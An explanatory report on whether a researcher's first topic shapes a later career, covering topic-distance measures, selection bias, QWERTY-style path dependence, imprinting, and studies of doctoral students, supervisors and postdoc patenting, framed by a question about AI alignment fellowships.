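# How early research topics shape scientific careers, and whether alignment fellowships fix researchers to an agenda

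## What path dependence in a research career means

Scientists tend to keep working near the subject they started on. For example, a student might write a doctoral thesis on the surface proteins of one parasite, spend a postdoc on a related parasite, and twenty years later run a laboratory that studies the same family of organisms. The first project may have caused this, in which case supervisors and funders who assign first projects may be deciding much more than a student's next four years. But the student may have chosen that laboratory because parasites already fascinated her, and she would have come to study them from any starting point.

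The question has arisen more recently in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Newcomers can enter the field through fellowships such as MATS, which last about three months and put each fellow on a project under an experienced researcher. Whether such a short period can fix the direction of a career depends on how longer periods do so.

In this report, a topic is a set of closely related research questions, which analysts usually identify from the words, references or citations of papers. A research agenda is a programme of work with a shared aim and method, broader than one project and narrower than a field. An example is interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. A supervisor guides a doctoral student or postdoc, and a mentor guides a fellow. Topic mobility is movement between topics, while job mobility is movement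 between employers, sectors or countries. One can easily happen without the other. Borjas and Doran (2012) point out in *Cognitive Mobility* that a professor can turn to entirely different questions while keeping the same post, title and pay.

Persistence means that a researcher's later work resembles their earlier work, for whatever reason. Path dependence is persistence caused by the early topic itself, so that a different start would have led to a different later career. Lock-in is path dependence strong enough to keep a researcher on a topic even though another would now be the better choice if switching were free. Imprinting is the lasting influence of the environment a person met during a short formative period. It differs somewhat from the other three because what lasts need not be a topic.

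### How far a researcher has moved

There is nothing to explain until somebody has measured persistence. Analysts do this with a topic distance, a number from 0 (the same) to 1 (nothing shared). A common version looks at which journals a paper cites. Suppose a researcher's past papers contain eight references to journal A, two to journal B and none to journal C, and that her new paper cites A once and C three times. Write the counts as two lists, $u = (8, 2, 0)$ and $v = (1, 0, 3)$. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives 8. The lengths of the lists are $\sqrt{68} \approx 8.25$ and $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, and dividing 8 by their product gives a cosine similarity of 0.31. The distance is the remainder:

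$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \approx 1 - 0.31 = 0.69$$

A new piece of work counts as a pivot if it is far from the researcher's earlier work, as this one is. The distance depends only on the proportions of the references, so it would still be 0.69 if the past papers had ten times as many references in the same mix.

The choice of which past papers to compare matters a lot more. Suppose the counts above cover only the last few years, and the same researcher cited journal C ten times earlier in her career. Against her whole record of (8, 2, 10), the new paper's distance drops to 0.07. The paper looks like a big change of topic when compared with her recent work, but like a return to an earlier topic when compared with her whole record. Someone whose work changes only a little each year may also end up far from their doctoral topic, so a low distance between consecutive papers is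 not evidence that they have kept to it.

The measure doesn't account for methods. A statistician who spends ten years on crop yields and then fits the same models to hospital records will cite new journals and look like a pivoter, though most of her skills carry over. The calculation also treats any two journals as equally unrelated, so switching between two journals on the same subject counts as a move. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a commissioned public review of a study of pivots, lists the use of journals instead of fields among its concerns. Using fields also has problems, because the label is assigned to the paper and not to each author. A mathematician on a fluid mechanics paper may have supplied a proof without learning any physics, a limitation Borjas and Doran acknowledge in their own data in *The Specialization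 of Scientists*.

Changes in an average distance also need careful interpretation. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the average pivot of advanced authors rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while that of junior authors stayed fairly stable. These averages are consistent with language models making unfamiliar fields easier to enter for people who already know one field well, but also with language models mostly changing how people write and what they cite.

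### Selection and influence

Even a perfect measure of distance would not show whether an early topic causes researchers to stay near it. People choose topics that already suit them, or supervisors choose people who suit the topic, and this selection produces persistence even if the topic itself has no influence.

A lottery would separate persistence from the influence of the first topic. Imagine a department that randomly assigns half its students to start on topic A and half on topic B. Years later, 70% of those who started on A work on A, and so do 40% of those who started on B. Persistence on A is 70%. Because the lottery made the two groups alike in everything except the assignment, 40% of the A group would have ended up on A even if they had started on B. The influence of the first topic is the difference, 30 percentage points. If being assigned a topic doesn't drive any student away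 from it, four in seven of the students who stayed on A would have ended up there anyway.

Now suppose the same students choose their first topic instead of being assigned one by lottery. On the figures above, 40% of them will later work on A regardless of where they start, 30% will not, and 30% will do so only if they start on A. If the first group picks A, the second picks B, and the third splits evenly, everyone who started on A later works on A, and nobody who started on B does. The observed gap is 100 percentage points, although the true influence of the first topic is still 30.

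The example is deliberately extreme, since real students don't know their own interests this well. But the error usually runs in this direction, and it affects any study that only follows people from their first topic to their later ones. Departments don't hold such lotteries, so researchers have to look for situations that resemble one or measure people's leanings beforehand, as one study of postdocs and their supervisors' patenting tries to do.

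### Where the idea of path dependence comes from

The term "path dependence" came to the study of careers from economic history. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which events far in the past, including chance events, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs were multiplying. Teachers of the new method of touch typing then happened to adapt it to Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices owned. By the mid-1890s, the industry was converging on QWERTY.

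David attributed the persistence of the QWERTY keyboard to three conditions. The machine and the typist's skills had to match (he called this technical interrelatedness), each new user made the system cheaper for the next, and the investment was hard to undo. The last condition applies best to science, because the expensive investment was in people's skills. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply by then, but retraining a typist was expensive, so they adapted the machines to typists' habits.

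He illustrated the process with an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, drawing red first raises the chance of red on the next draw from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. The share of red eventually settles anywhere between none and all, depending on the early draws, so those draws have a lasting effect even though neither colour has to take over. In versions of the urn where the leading colour's chance of being drawn rises strongly enough with its lead, one colour does take over completely. As in the simple urn, a first topic can influence a career for decades without crowding out everything else.

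*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) analyzes the case in which one option wins. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Some adopters prefer A and others prefer B. Because they arrive in random order, A's lead over B rises and falls until it is large enough that even people who prefer B do better with A. From then on, everyone chooses A. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the article that grew out of this paper, adds that the winner need not be the efficient choice and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

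In Arthur's model many people each choose once, whereas in a career one person chooses repeatedly, but his arithmetic still works. A simple version of the payoffs, set out by the economic historian Puffert in *Path dependence*, can be read as the returns to one researcher's own experience. Suppose that with no experience of either topic, her payoff is 10 from B and 8 from A, and that every ten units of experience on a topic add 1 to its payoff. Her supervisor assigns her A. If she can choose again after ten units, A's payoff is 9 and B's is still 10, so she goes back to B and the assignment has no lasting effect. If she can first choose again after thirty units, A's payoff is 11, so she stays, and every further project on A widens the gap.

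The numbers are arbitrary, but real careers may have a similar threshold. A short period on an assigned topic may have no effect on a researcher's later career, even if a longer period would have determined its direction. The threshold depends on how strongly the researcher originally preferred another topic and how quickly experience makes the assigned one more worthwhile. A doctorate could therefore have a lasting effect that a fellowship lacks entirely, not just a proportionally larger one.

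### Imprinting

In a 1965 essay, reprinted in his selected papers as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that founders build organisations from the social arrangements available at the time, and that the basic structure then tends to persist. His example is the urban building industry, with its craft workers, specialised subcontractors and trade unions. That form developed in European cities before the industrial revolution and outlasted the conditions that produced it. Stinchcombe thought it survived both because it suits the problems of building and because tradition and vested interest protect it. The first reason matters for studying careers too, since a pattern that began early may last because it still works.

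Later writers extended the idea from organisations to people. In *Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined it as a process in which a person or organisation is unusually open to influence for a brief period, takes on features of its surroundings during that time, and keeps those features even though the surroundings later change a good deal.

Imprinting and path dependence can look the same from outside, but they require different evidence. In the urn and in Arthur's model, the early event matters because later events keep reinforcing it. If that reinforcement stops, for instance because the grant programme closes and the collaborators scatter, the early event's hold should weaken, whereas an imprint should survive. Imprinting also covers traits that carry over between topics. A student who learns from a supervisor to distrust complicated models, and still distrusts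 them after moving to an unrelated field, shows an imprint without any persistence of topic. The distinction is awkward for a three-month fellowship, because imprinting needs only a short period, provided it is a sensitive one, while reinforcement needs time.

### How a first topic could keep its hold

Accumulated skill is the most obvious mechanism. Researchers learn the literature, instruments and techniques of a topic during their first project, and they would have to start almost from scratch if they switched to another. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) added that the amount to learn grows as a field accumulates results, which he called the burden of knowledge. Newcomers therefore start contributing new work later in life or specialize more narrowly. Either response makes learning a second topic less attractive.

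Mathematicians' publication records show this narrowing over several decades. In *The Specialization of Scientists*, Borjas and Doran sorted the papers of mathematicians and other theoretical scientists into 63 fields. Those who began publishing in the late 1940s worked in about 3.8 fields over the next thirty years, compared with 2.9 for those who began in the late 1970s. The average scientist in the earliest cohort took 18 years to reach a third field, while the average in a cohort that started about 25 years later was around 30.

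Besides counting fields, they squared each field's share of a scientist's papers, added the squares, and divided one by the total to get the effective number of topics. A scientist with three quarters of their papers in one field and a quarter in another has an effective number of 1.6, which is a fairer description than 2. The same formula can describe how varied a whole field of research is.

The burden of knowledge is a likely but unproven cause of the narrowing. Larger scientific communities also encourage specialisation, though Borjas and Doran found that effect to be small. A bigger problem for Jones's account is that the narrowing stalled around 1990 and even reversed slightly, although scientists had no less to learn. Borjas and Doran suspect teamwork was the reason, since papers with more authors more often take a scientist into a new field. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the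 Returns to Collaboration?* provides a sharper test by studying the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly gave Western scholars access to mathematics they had not seen. In the subfields where Soviet work was rich, teams grew more than elsewhere and scholars became more specialised, as one would expect if there was more to learn.

As a field accumulates knowledge, its language also changes. Berkes and Gaetani (2026) found that new ideas spread less beyond their field of origin than they did four decades ago, and that papers with more technical language spread less than others. A researcher who wants to change fields has to learn the new field's terminology as well as its results.

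A researcher who publishes repeatedly on one topic builds a reputation among the people who work on it, and they read, cite and invite her. Among 29,197 biomedical researchers, de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, found about 25% more citations per paper for each standard deviation of extra specialisation, and as much as 75% more early in a career. The measured penalty for pivots is consistent with this. But the study's main sample consists of people who went on to publish at least a hundred papers, so anyone who specialised early in a topic that then died out is probably missing from it. In the same data, researchers who changed direction more between one three-year period and the next tended to gain citations afterwards, though de Rassenfosse and colleagues do not treat this result as causal. Specialising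 is compatible with changing direction, because a researcher can work on few topics at a time and still replace them.

Working on a topic brings a researcher collaborators, along with data, equipment and half-finished papers that make the next joint project on it easier. Collaborators may also help a researcher move to a new topic. According to Borjas and Doran, mathematicians who entered a new field with co-authors were more likely to publish in it again on their own.

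Funders and other evaluators also make it harder to change direction. Grant panels want evidence that applicants can do the proposed work, and the easiest evidence to supply is similar earlier work. One grant then pays for the results that support the next application. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that even people applying for a doctorate outside their previous discipline do worse in admissions, although they have little expertise, reputation or network to lose. Losing those assets therefore can't fully explain why changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage. Evaluators may also doubt an applicant's training or fit, and a recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove much of that doubt.

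Taste is the hardest mechanism to observe. People come to like what they are good at, and their first topic gives them a sense of what a good question looks like. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes an analysis of 12.5 million scholars by the sociologist James Evans and colleagues, in which the average age of a scientist's references rose by about one month per year of career. Evans compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want the old hits, but that comparison is about reputation, which shows how hard it is to separate reputation from taste. If a scientist always cited the same papers, the average age of their references would rise by twelve months a year, so one month is a slow drift in people who otherwise keep up with new work.

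### When moving pays

All of this meets in a single decision. Call the value of staying on the old topic $V_{old}$, the value of the new one $V_{new}$ and the switching cost $C$, which is whatever the researcher loses in time, output, recognition or funding by changing. She should move only if

$$V_{new} - V_{old} > C.$$

In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran assume that a researcher changes topic if the gain exceeds the cost, which includes retraining, building a new network of collaborators and moving to another institution. The gain covers all future years, with later years counting for less. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* likewise compares the discounted gain from changing with the cost. If a new topic would yield half a paper more each year but moving means writing six fewer papers, then, ignoring discounting, a researcher with thirty years left gains fifteen papers and should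 move, while one with ten years left gains five and should stay, even if their tastes and skills are identical.

Researchers may stay with a topic even when its prospects worsen. Borjas and Doran consider mathematicians whose field suddenly becomes less rewarding, and write that they leave if and only if the loss is larger than the switching cost. The condition is a little stricter than that, because someone who chose a topic freely was presumably better off there by some margin. The loss must exceed that margin plus the switching cost before she leaves.

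Under this inequality, a researcher is locked in only when the new topic would be better for her, but by less than $C$. If the gain is larger than $C$, she leaves. If $V_{new}$ is below $V_{old}$, she stays because the old topic is better for her. If that is because her early training gave her a lasting love of it, her career shows path dependence without lock-in.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose objections Puffert reviews, would not call this sort of lock-in a mistake. If the drawbacks of a move outweigh its benefits, staying is the best option available, and calling it inefficient means comparing it with a world in which retraining takes no time, money or effort. They argue that when the benefits do outweigh the drawbacks, people with foresight and some means of coordinating will find a way to change. They also attacked the keyboard example, citing studies in which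 the rival Dvorak layout had an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most, too little to justify retraining, so QWERTY may well be path dependent without having put typists at much of a disadvantage.

Puffert replies that the interesting cases are those in which nobody could foresee the payoffs in time, and the choice of a first research topic looks like one of them. A first-year student can hardly know which topics will be fruitful in twenty years, and by the time she knows, switching would already take a lot of retraining. The objection also covers only the losses and gains that somebody takes into account. A researcher deciding whether to switch weighs years of retraining against her own later papers. If her field has too many people on one topic and too few on another, her move would also benefit colleagues, who do none of the retraining. Staying can therefore be right for her but leave the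 field with a worse spread of topics than its members would choose together.

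## How doctoral topics relate to supervisors' topics and later work

Doctoral students usually choose or are given a first topic close to their supervisor's research, but some start much further from it than others. If the first topic influences a career, students who start close should go on to have different careers from those who start far away.

Woo and Shibayama (2026), in *Reproduction of Scientists*, made this comparison for 17,010 supervisors at US universities and 78,102 of their doctoral students. They used a language model to turn the title and abstract of each dissertation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for the title of each paper the supervisor had published in roughly the previous decade. The student's distance from the supervisor was the median of one minus the cosine similarity between the dissertation and each paper. They left out papers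 that supervisors had written with their students, since these would automatically reduce the distance.

Woo and Shibayama describe the average distance of 0.70 as reasonable similarity, although 1 on this scale means nothing in common. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far a dissertation usually is from the papers of another supervisor in the same field. A usual distance of 0.95 would mean that students follow their own supervisors quite closely, but 0.72 would mean that they hardly follow them at all.

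Using the median also overstates how far some students move from their supervisors' topics. Suppose a supervisor has written two papers on malaria and three on sleeping sickness, and a student's dissertation on malaria lies at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 from those papers. The student's median distance is 0.75, although her dissertation is on one of her supervisor's two subjects.

Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024), in *Research independence*, avoided this problem by comparing each thesis with only the supervisor's most similar paper, which would give the malaria student a distance of 0.2. They studied 42,630 theses in science, engineering and mathematics from French universities. One supervisor had published on the mechanics of inflatable tubes. A student who modelled the buckling of pressurised tubes had a distance of 0.058, and another, who modelled the growth of marine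 organisms on boats and oil platforms, had a distance of 0.152. Distances in that study run only from 0 to 0.3, and 0.152 is two standard deviations above the French average. These distances come from a different language model, so they aren't comparable with the American 0.70.

### Breadth, output and leaving research

American students who started on topics further from their supervisor's went on to cover a wider range of topics, published slightly less and, if anything, stopped publishing slightly sooner. Woo and Shibayama estimated these relationships twice, once using the average distance for all of a supervisor's students and once using the distance of the student's own dissertation. The table shows the change associated with one standard deviation more distance, about 0.1 on their scale. The estimates control for field, year, the supervisor's citations and whether the student and supervisor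 trained at elite universities.

| Student's later career | Supervisor's average distance | Student's own distance |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of topics, in standard deviations | +0.067 | +0.059 |
| Papers, for a career of given length | −1.1% | −2.0% |
| Risk of ceasing to publish at any given time | +0.8% (not significant) | +1.1% |

These effects are very small. For someone who would otherwise publish 25 papers, 2% is half a paper. The estimated increase in the risk of leaving is about 1%, and with the supervisor's average it is too small to distinguish from chance, whereas a doctorate from an elite university is associated with a 15% lower risk.

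The disadvantage of working further from a supervisor's topic was larger for students of supervisors who trained few people. When a supervisor had only three doctoral students, a student whose topic was one standard deviation further from the supervisor's published about 4% fewer papers and had a 4% higher risk of leaving. With eight students, both differences disappeared. Woo and Shibayama suggest that students in small groups get more of their supervisor's attention, and that this attention helps less when the two work on different topics.

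In fast-changing fields, the relationship between distance from the supervisor's topic and leaving reverses. Woo and Shibayama measured a field's speed by how much of the vocabulary in its paper titles was new. In a field two standard deviations slower than average, starting one standard deviation further from the supervisor's topic was associated with a 5% higher risk of leaving, but in a field two standard deviations faster than average it was associated with a 3% lower risk. The association turns negative in fields only moderately faster than average. Woo and Shibayama suggest that new jobs in such fields open up outside the supervisor's expertise. Another possible explanation is that the comparison includes supervisors' papers up to ten years old, so a student in a fast-changing field may look distant simply because her topic is up to date.

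The result for breadth is the most relevant to path dependence, and Woo and Shibayama interpret it as a sign that doctoral training has a lasting influence on the choice of topics. But they measure breadth by the distance between a student's two least similar papers, which can include papers written with the supervisor. A student whose dissertation is far from her supervisor's work, and who also helps with one of the supervisor's papers, will have a broad record by the time she graduates, even if she never changes topic again. Some of the association may therefore result from how breadth is measured. The association is also weak, as the distance of a student's dissertation from the supervisor's work alone accounts for about half a percent of the variation in breadth.

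Breadth is also different from persistence. A student whose dissertation is far from her supervisor's work might stay on that topic for thirty years or change topics every five. If students who start far from their supervisors do range more widely afterwards, they probably picked up a lasting habit of exploring during the doctorate, rather than an attachment to a topic.

In France, doctoral students whose topics were further from their supervisors' were slightly more likely to stay in research. Patsali and colleagues counted students as starting an academic career if they published at least one paper from an academic institution during a five-year period after the doctorate, which 49% did. One standard deviation more distance was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of doing so. Most of this difference came from the quarter of students whose topics were closest to their supervisors',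 who were about three points less likely to continue than everyone else. Among the other students, the chance did not rise with distance.

The French students who stayed in academia also published about 2% more papers for each standard deviation of distance from their supervisor's topic, while the Americans published 2% fewer. But the French students' papers received 8% fewer citations, and the students were 1.3 percentage points less likely to work abroad. Patsali and colleagues think that students who leave their supervisor's subject lose the benefit of the supervisor's name and contacts.

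The two studies differ in country, in measure and in how long they followed people, and any of these differences could explain why one found a small positive effect and the other a small negative one. The French results also vary by field. In mathematics and in the biomedical and chemical sciences, students whose topics were further from their supervisors' were more likely to have academic careers, but this was not the case in engineering or physics. Neither study gives students much reason to choose a topic by its distance from their supervisor's. In France, publishing a paper during the doctorate was associated with a 31-point higher chance of an academic career, compared with one point for distance.

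### Following a supervisor and adding something new

If we measure only the distance between a student's topics and her supervisor's, a student who has left those topics can look the same as one who still works on them but has added others. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, separated the two cases in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They write in their abstract that they analysed over 500,000 students, but in their methods they count about half a million student-supervisor pairs, formed by about 80,000 scientists. Many people therefore appear in several pairs, for instance as the student of more than one senior researcher and later as a supervisor.

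For each student and supervisor, Xing and colleagues linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both. They then used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked papers, and counted each cluster of at least ten papers as a topic. They sorted students into three groups: those who worked only on their supervisor's topics, those who worked on both these and new topics, and those who worked only on new topics.

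Most of the elite students, the fifth with the most citations, worked on both their supervisor's topics and new ones. Few of them worked only on their supervisor's topics, which was more common among students in general. Working only on new topics was the rarest choice, and the elite made it slightly less often than everyone else.

Students also tended to follow their supervisors into side topics, on which the supervisor had published relatively little. About 37% of all students eventually had more impact than their supervisor on the side topics but not on the main ones, while only about 1% did the reverse. Xing and colleagues suggest that a supervisor's main topics are too crowded for a newcomer to stand out. But part of the gap arises because it is easier to overtake supervisors on topics where they have written fewer papers.

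Students also drifted away from their supervisors' main topics over time. In the first ten years, they earned similar numbers of citations from their supervisors' main and side topics, and the fewest from new topics. After about twenty years, new topics had earned them more citations in total than their supervisors' main topics. The supervisor's influence on what a scientist studies evidently weakens, but topics that a student added early in her own career could still limit what she studies decades later. Comparing students' topics with their supervisors' can't detect that effect.

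Xing and colleagues also report that students did best at a moderate distance from their supervisors. They measured distance here by the average number of links, $L$, on the shortest path between a student's papers and the supervisor's papers, and fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{impact} = a + bL - cL^2.$$

With $b$ and $c$ both positive, impact rises with distance up to $L = b/2c$ and then falls, forming an inverted U. This curve appeared in all three fields, even after controls for factors such as the student's early output and the supervisor's citations.

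The falling side of the curve may partly be an artefact of how distance is measured. When no path connects two papers, Xing and colleagues set their distance to the longest path length found in the network. A rarely cited paper has few or no links, so low impact will itself tend to make students look far from their supervisors. The distance also covers a whole career. A scientist who wrote her dissertation on exactly her supervisor's subject and changed direction at forty could sit at the top of the curve, so the curve gives little guidance on where to start.

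### Grants and prizes

Research on supervisors seems to support contradictory advice for young scientists. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 new biomedical faculty who had trained in 5,632 US laboratories between 1985 and 2009. Over their first ten years as independent scientists, those whose research overlapped more with their supervisor's were more likely to win the main US federal grant for independent biomedical projects, won more money from it, and published more papers. Overlap was unrelated to how disruptive their work was, meaning the extent to which later papers cited it instead of the earlier work it built on.

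Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the records of 37,157 supervisors and students. Students were more likely to win scientific prizes and to enter the US National Academy of Sciences if they worked on topics unlike their supervisor's, and less likely if they wrote a larger share of their papers with the supervisor. The odds of winning a prize were almost four fifths lower for students who wrote all their papers with the supervisor than for those who wrote none with them.

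The studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because they measure success differently and at different ages. A new laboratory head applying for a grant has to persuade a panel that she can do the work, and continuing the research she did in training helps her do that. Prizes usually come much later and reward work that is recognisably the scientist's own. Patsali and colleagues point out that when a student works on the supervisor's agenda, the supervisor gets most of the credit. A scientist might therefore do best by staying close to the supervisor's topics at first and moving away later, which is roughly what the successful students in the study by Xing and colleagues did. In chemistry and neuroscience, that study found that joint papers with the supervisor in a student's first five years were associated with higher impact and later ones with lower impact. In physics, even the early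 ones were associated with lower impact.

Ding and colleagues tried to find out why overlap helps. Students might inherit their supervisor's reputation, or they might learn skills that are hard to write down and most useful on the same kind of problem. An earlier version of the study, with 15,271 young scientists, tested the reputation explanation by looking at supervisors who won major scientific awards. The awards raised the supervisors' status for reasons unrelated to what their former students were doing at the time. The advantage of overlap shrank as the supervisor's status increased, whereas it should have grown if reputation were the main benefit of staying close.

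This favours skill over reputation as the reason for staying near a first topic. The test isn't decisive, because a student could benefit from a famous supervisor's reputation but lose more if that supervisor is also a stronger competitor and gets even more of the credit from outsiders for work in her area.

### Time spent on the first topic

How long a student stays on their first topic may matter, as well as what the topic is. Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about the time they had spent on each topic during their doctorate and postdoc, and traced their papers for 15 years after the doctorate. Those who had spent a moderate time on their first topic produced the most novel work. Those who moved on quickly learned less, and those who stayed too long made fewer novel discoveries, even after they switched topics.

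Mattsson and Shibayama call this lock-in, but it differs from lock-in as defined earlier, since these scientists did leave the topic. Their way of working seems to have lasted. Time they spent finding and formulating a research question on the topic was associated with more novelty, and time spent producing results was associated with less. Mattsson and Shibayama found that both associations lasted for more than ten years after a change of topic. They think that students who try out questions, and fail with some of them, learn a skill they can use anywhere.

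If so, a supervisor who hands a student a well-defined problem and three years of experiments may limit her more than the subject does. But students who enjoy looking for questions would probably spend more time doing it and produce more original work later, whoever supervised them. The survey also relied on people's memories of how they had divided their time years before, and scientists who now think of themselves as original may remember exploring more than they did.

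### Who works far from their supervisor

These results are all associations, because nobody assigned students to topics at random. A supervisor might let a promising student choose her own problem and give a struggling one a safe part of an existing project. Students whose topics were further from their supervisors' would then do better because they were already more able. But a supervisor can also lose interest in a student and leave her to find a topic alone. Distance could therefore reflect trust in some laboratories and neglect in others, which may be partly why the average associations are so small and change sign between studies.

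In the French data, students whose topics were far from their supervisors' were younger, more often men and more often French, and their supervisors had fewer citations and smaller networks. Students who published during the doctorate, but not with their supervisor, also had more distant topics. Patsali and colleagues controlled for these differences when they estimated how topic distance affected careers, but they had no measure of ability or ambition.

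Other designs remove part of the problem. Woo and Shibayama used an average for each supervisor, so their result depends less on any one student's ability, although supervisors who give students freedom may also attract students who want it. Ding and colleagues, in the earlier version of their paper, compared students of the same supervisor, which rules out differences between laboratories but not between students in the same one. Ma and colleagues matched supervisors who later won a prize with others whose records had been equally good until then, and looked at students who had graduated before the prize. The two sets of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, so they were probably similar in ability. This is good evidence that prizewinning supervisors help their students, but it does little to support the finding about topics, because the ablest students in each set may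 still have been the ones who moved furthest from their supervisor's topics.

A different bias arises when a study includes only people who stayed in research. Suppose that 100 students start on topics close to their supervisor's and 100 start on distant ones, and that half of each group are exceptionally able. The able students always stay in research and publish 20 papers, whatever their topic. The others publish 10 papers if they stay, but half of them leave if they started close, and all of them leave if they started far away. Among those who stayed, the 75 close students would average 16.7 papers and the 50 distant students would average 20. Starting far away would seem to add more than three papers, although its only effect was that 25 more students left research.

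The study by Xing and colleagues is the most vulnerable to this problem. It includes only scientists with at least 20 papers, and its estimates of the inverted U cover only careers of 30 years or more. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many people tried to establish their own topics and then left academia. Ding and colleagues included only people who got faculty jobs. If working far from a supervisor's topics makes those jobs harder to get, the distant students in their sample are unusually strong, and the true advantage of overlap is larger than they found. If it makes the jobs easier to get, as the French results suggest, the true advantage is smaller.

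Woo and Shibayama's analysis includes people who stopped publishing, and 57% of its students had done so before 2018. But they could match only about 68% of American dissertation authors to any publications, so even their analysis omits students who left without publishing.

Those absences matter if unusual training makes careers more variable. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, and measured success by how many doctoral students each went on to supervise. Scientists whose supervisors had differing expertise were more likely to train many students, and also more likely to train none. A sample of established supervisors would include those who trained many students but leave out those who trained none.

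## Postdocs who took up their supervisors' patenting

Students and supervisors often choose each other for their topics, so similar topics are weak evidence of influence. A shared trait that neither considered when choosing would be better evidence. A young biologist might join a laboratory for the protein it studies and the city it is in, and learn only after arriving that its head patents every promising result. If she starts patenting too, and continues once she has her own laboratory, she may well have picked up the habit there.

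Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, studied whether supervisors influenced the academic biomedical scientists they trained, using records of the scientists' training and later professional activities. They found that young scientists adopted their supervisors' attitude to commercial science, and that supervisors who patented passed the practice on to the people they trained.

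Liu and colleagues call the choice of a laboratory "partially deliberate". People pair up on the few attributes that matter most for their work together, such as subject and location, and are then exposed to attitudes they did not consider. Any later resemblance between postdocs and their supervisors could still partly reflect selection, because the attributes people choose on may be related to the ones they ignore, so the analysis needs to adjust for this. For example, a postdoc who picks a laboratory for its work on drug targets is more likely to get a supervisor who patents, even if she has never thought about patents.

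### From a resemblance to an influence

The argument that supervisors caused the later patenting needs three premises:

1. Postdocs and supervisors match on a small number of attributes, which researchers can measure.
2. Among postdocs who are alike in those attributes, the ones already inclined to patent are no more likely than the others to get a supervisor who patents.
3. Among those same postdocs, the ones whose supervisors patented go on to patent more.

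If all three are true, something about working in those laboratories made the postdocs more likely to patent. It could have been the supervisor's example, but it could also have been colleagues who knew how to file a patent.

Liu and colleagues made the adjustment in two ways. One was to weight each scientist by the inverse of their probability of having the kind of supervisor they had. An invented example with 200 postdocs in two fields shows how this works.

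| Field | Supervisor patents | Postdocs | Share who later patent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug development | Yes | 80 | 50% | 1.25 |
| Drug development | No | 20 | 40% | 5 |
| Basic biology | Yes | 20 | 20% | 5 |
| Basic biology | No | 80 | 10% | 1.25 |

Before weighting, 44% of postdocs whose supervisors patent go on to patent themselves, compared with 16% of other postdocs, a gap of 28 percentage points. Much of the gap exists because postdocs in drug development patent more and also tend to have supervisors who patent. In that field the probability of having such a supervisor is 0.8, so each postdoc with one gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each postdoc without one gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. After weighting, both groups are split equally between the two fields, and the shares become 35% and 25%, which leaves a gap of 10 points as the estimated influence of supervisors.

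The other method, instrumental variables, relies on something that affects which supervisor a postdoc gets but has no other connection with her later patenting. Imagine that postdocs choose between two cities for family reasons. In one city 60% of them get a supervisor who patents, and in the other 40% do. If 32% of the first group later patent and 30% of the second, the estimated influence is

$$\frac{0.32 - 0.30}{0.60 - 0.40} = 0.10,$$

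or 10 percentage points again. This method doesn't require anyone to measure the postdocs' inclinations, provided that they are the same on average in both cities. But it fails if the first city also has more investors looking for inventions, because the city would then encourage patenting whoever the supervisor was.

### Whether postdocs really ignored patenting

The second premise is the weak one. A postdoc who hopes to start a company can easily find out who holds patents, and a supervisor with commercial plans may prefer applicants who seem interested in them. Postdocs may also choose supervisors who patent for other reasons. Some may like large, well-funded laboratories, for example, and both they and those laboratories may be more inclined to patent.

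In the invented example, a hidden preference could account for the whole gap that remains after weighting. Suppose that commercially minded postdocs are 30 percentage points more likely to patent than others in the same field, whoever supervises them. If they make up two thirds of the postdocs with patenting supervisors and one third of the rest, the two groups will differ by 10 points even though the supervisors have no influence. That is a very uneven split for a trait that supposedly played no part in the choice, and a milder preference would explain only part of the gap.

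In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010), Shalizi and Thomas prove that this problem is general. They imagine two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, or both may love thrills, which led them first to become friends through a fondness for roller coasters and then to jump. If nobody has measured the love of thrills, data on who befriended whom and who jumped can't separate the two explanations without strong further assumptions. Knowing how each friend behaved earlier doesn't solve the problem, so a study of postdocs can't solve it just by controlling for the patents they held before they joined the laboratory.

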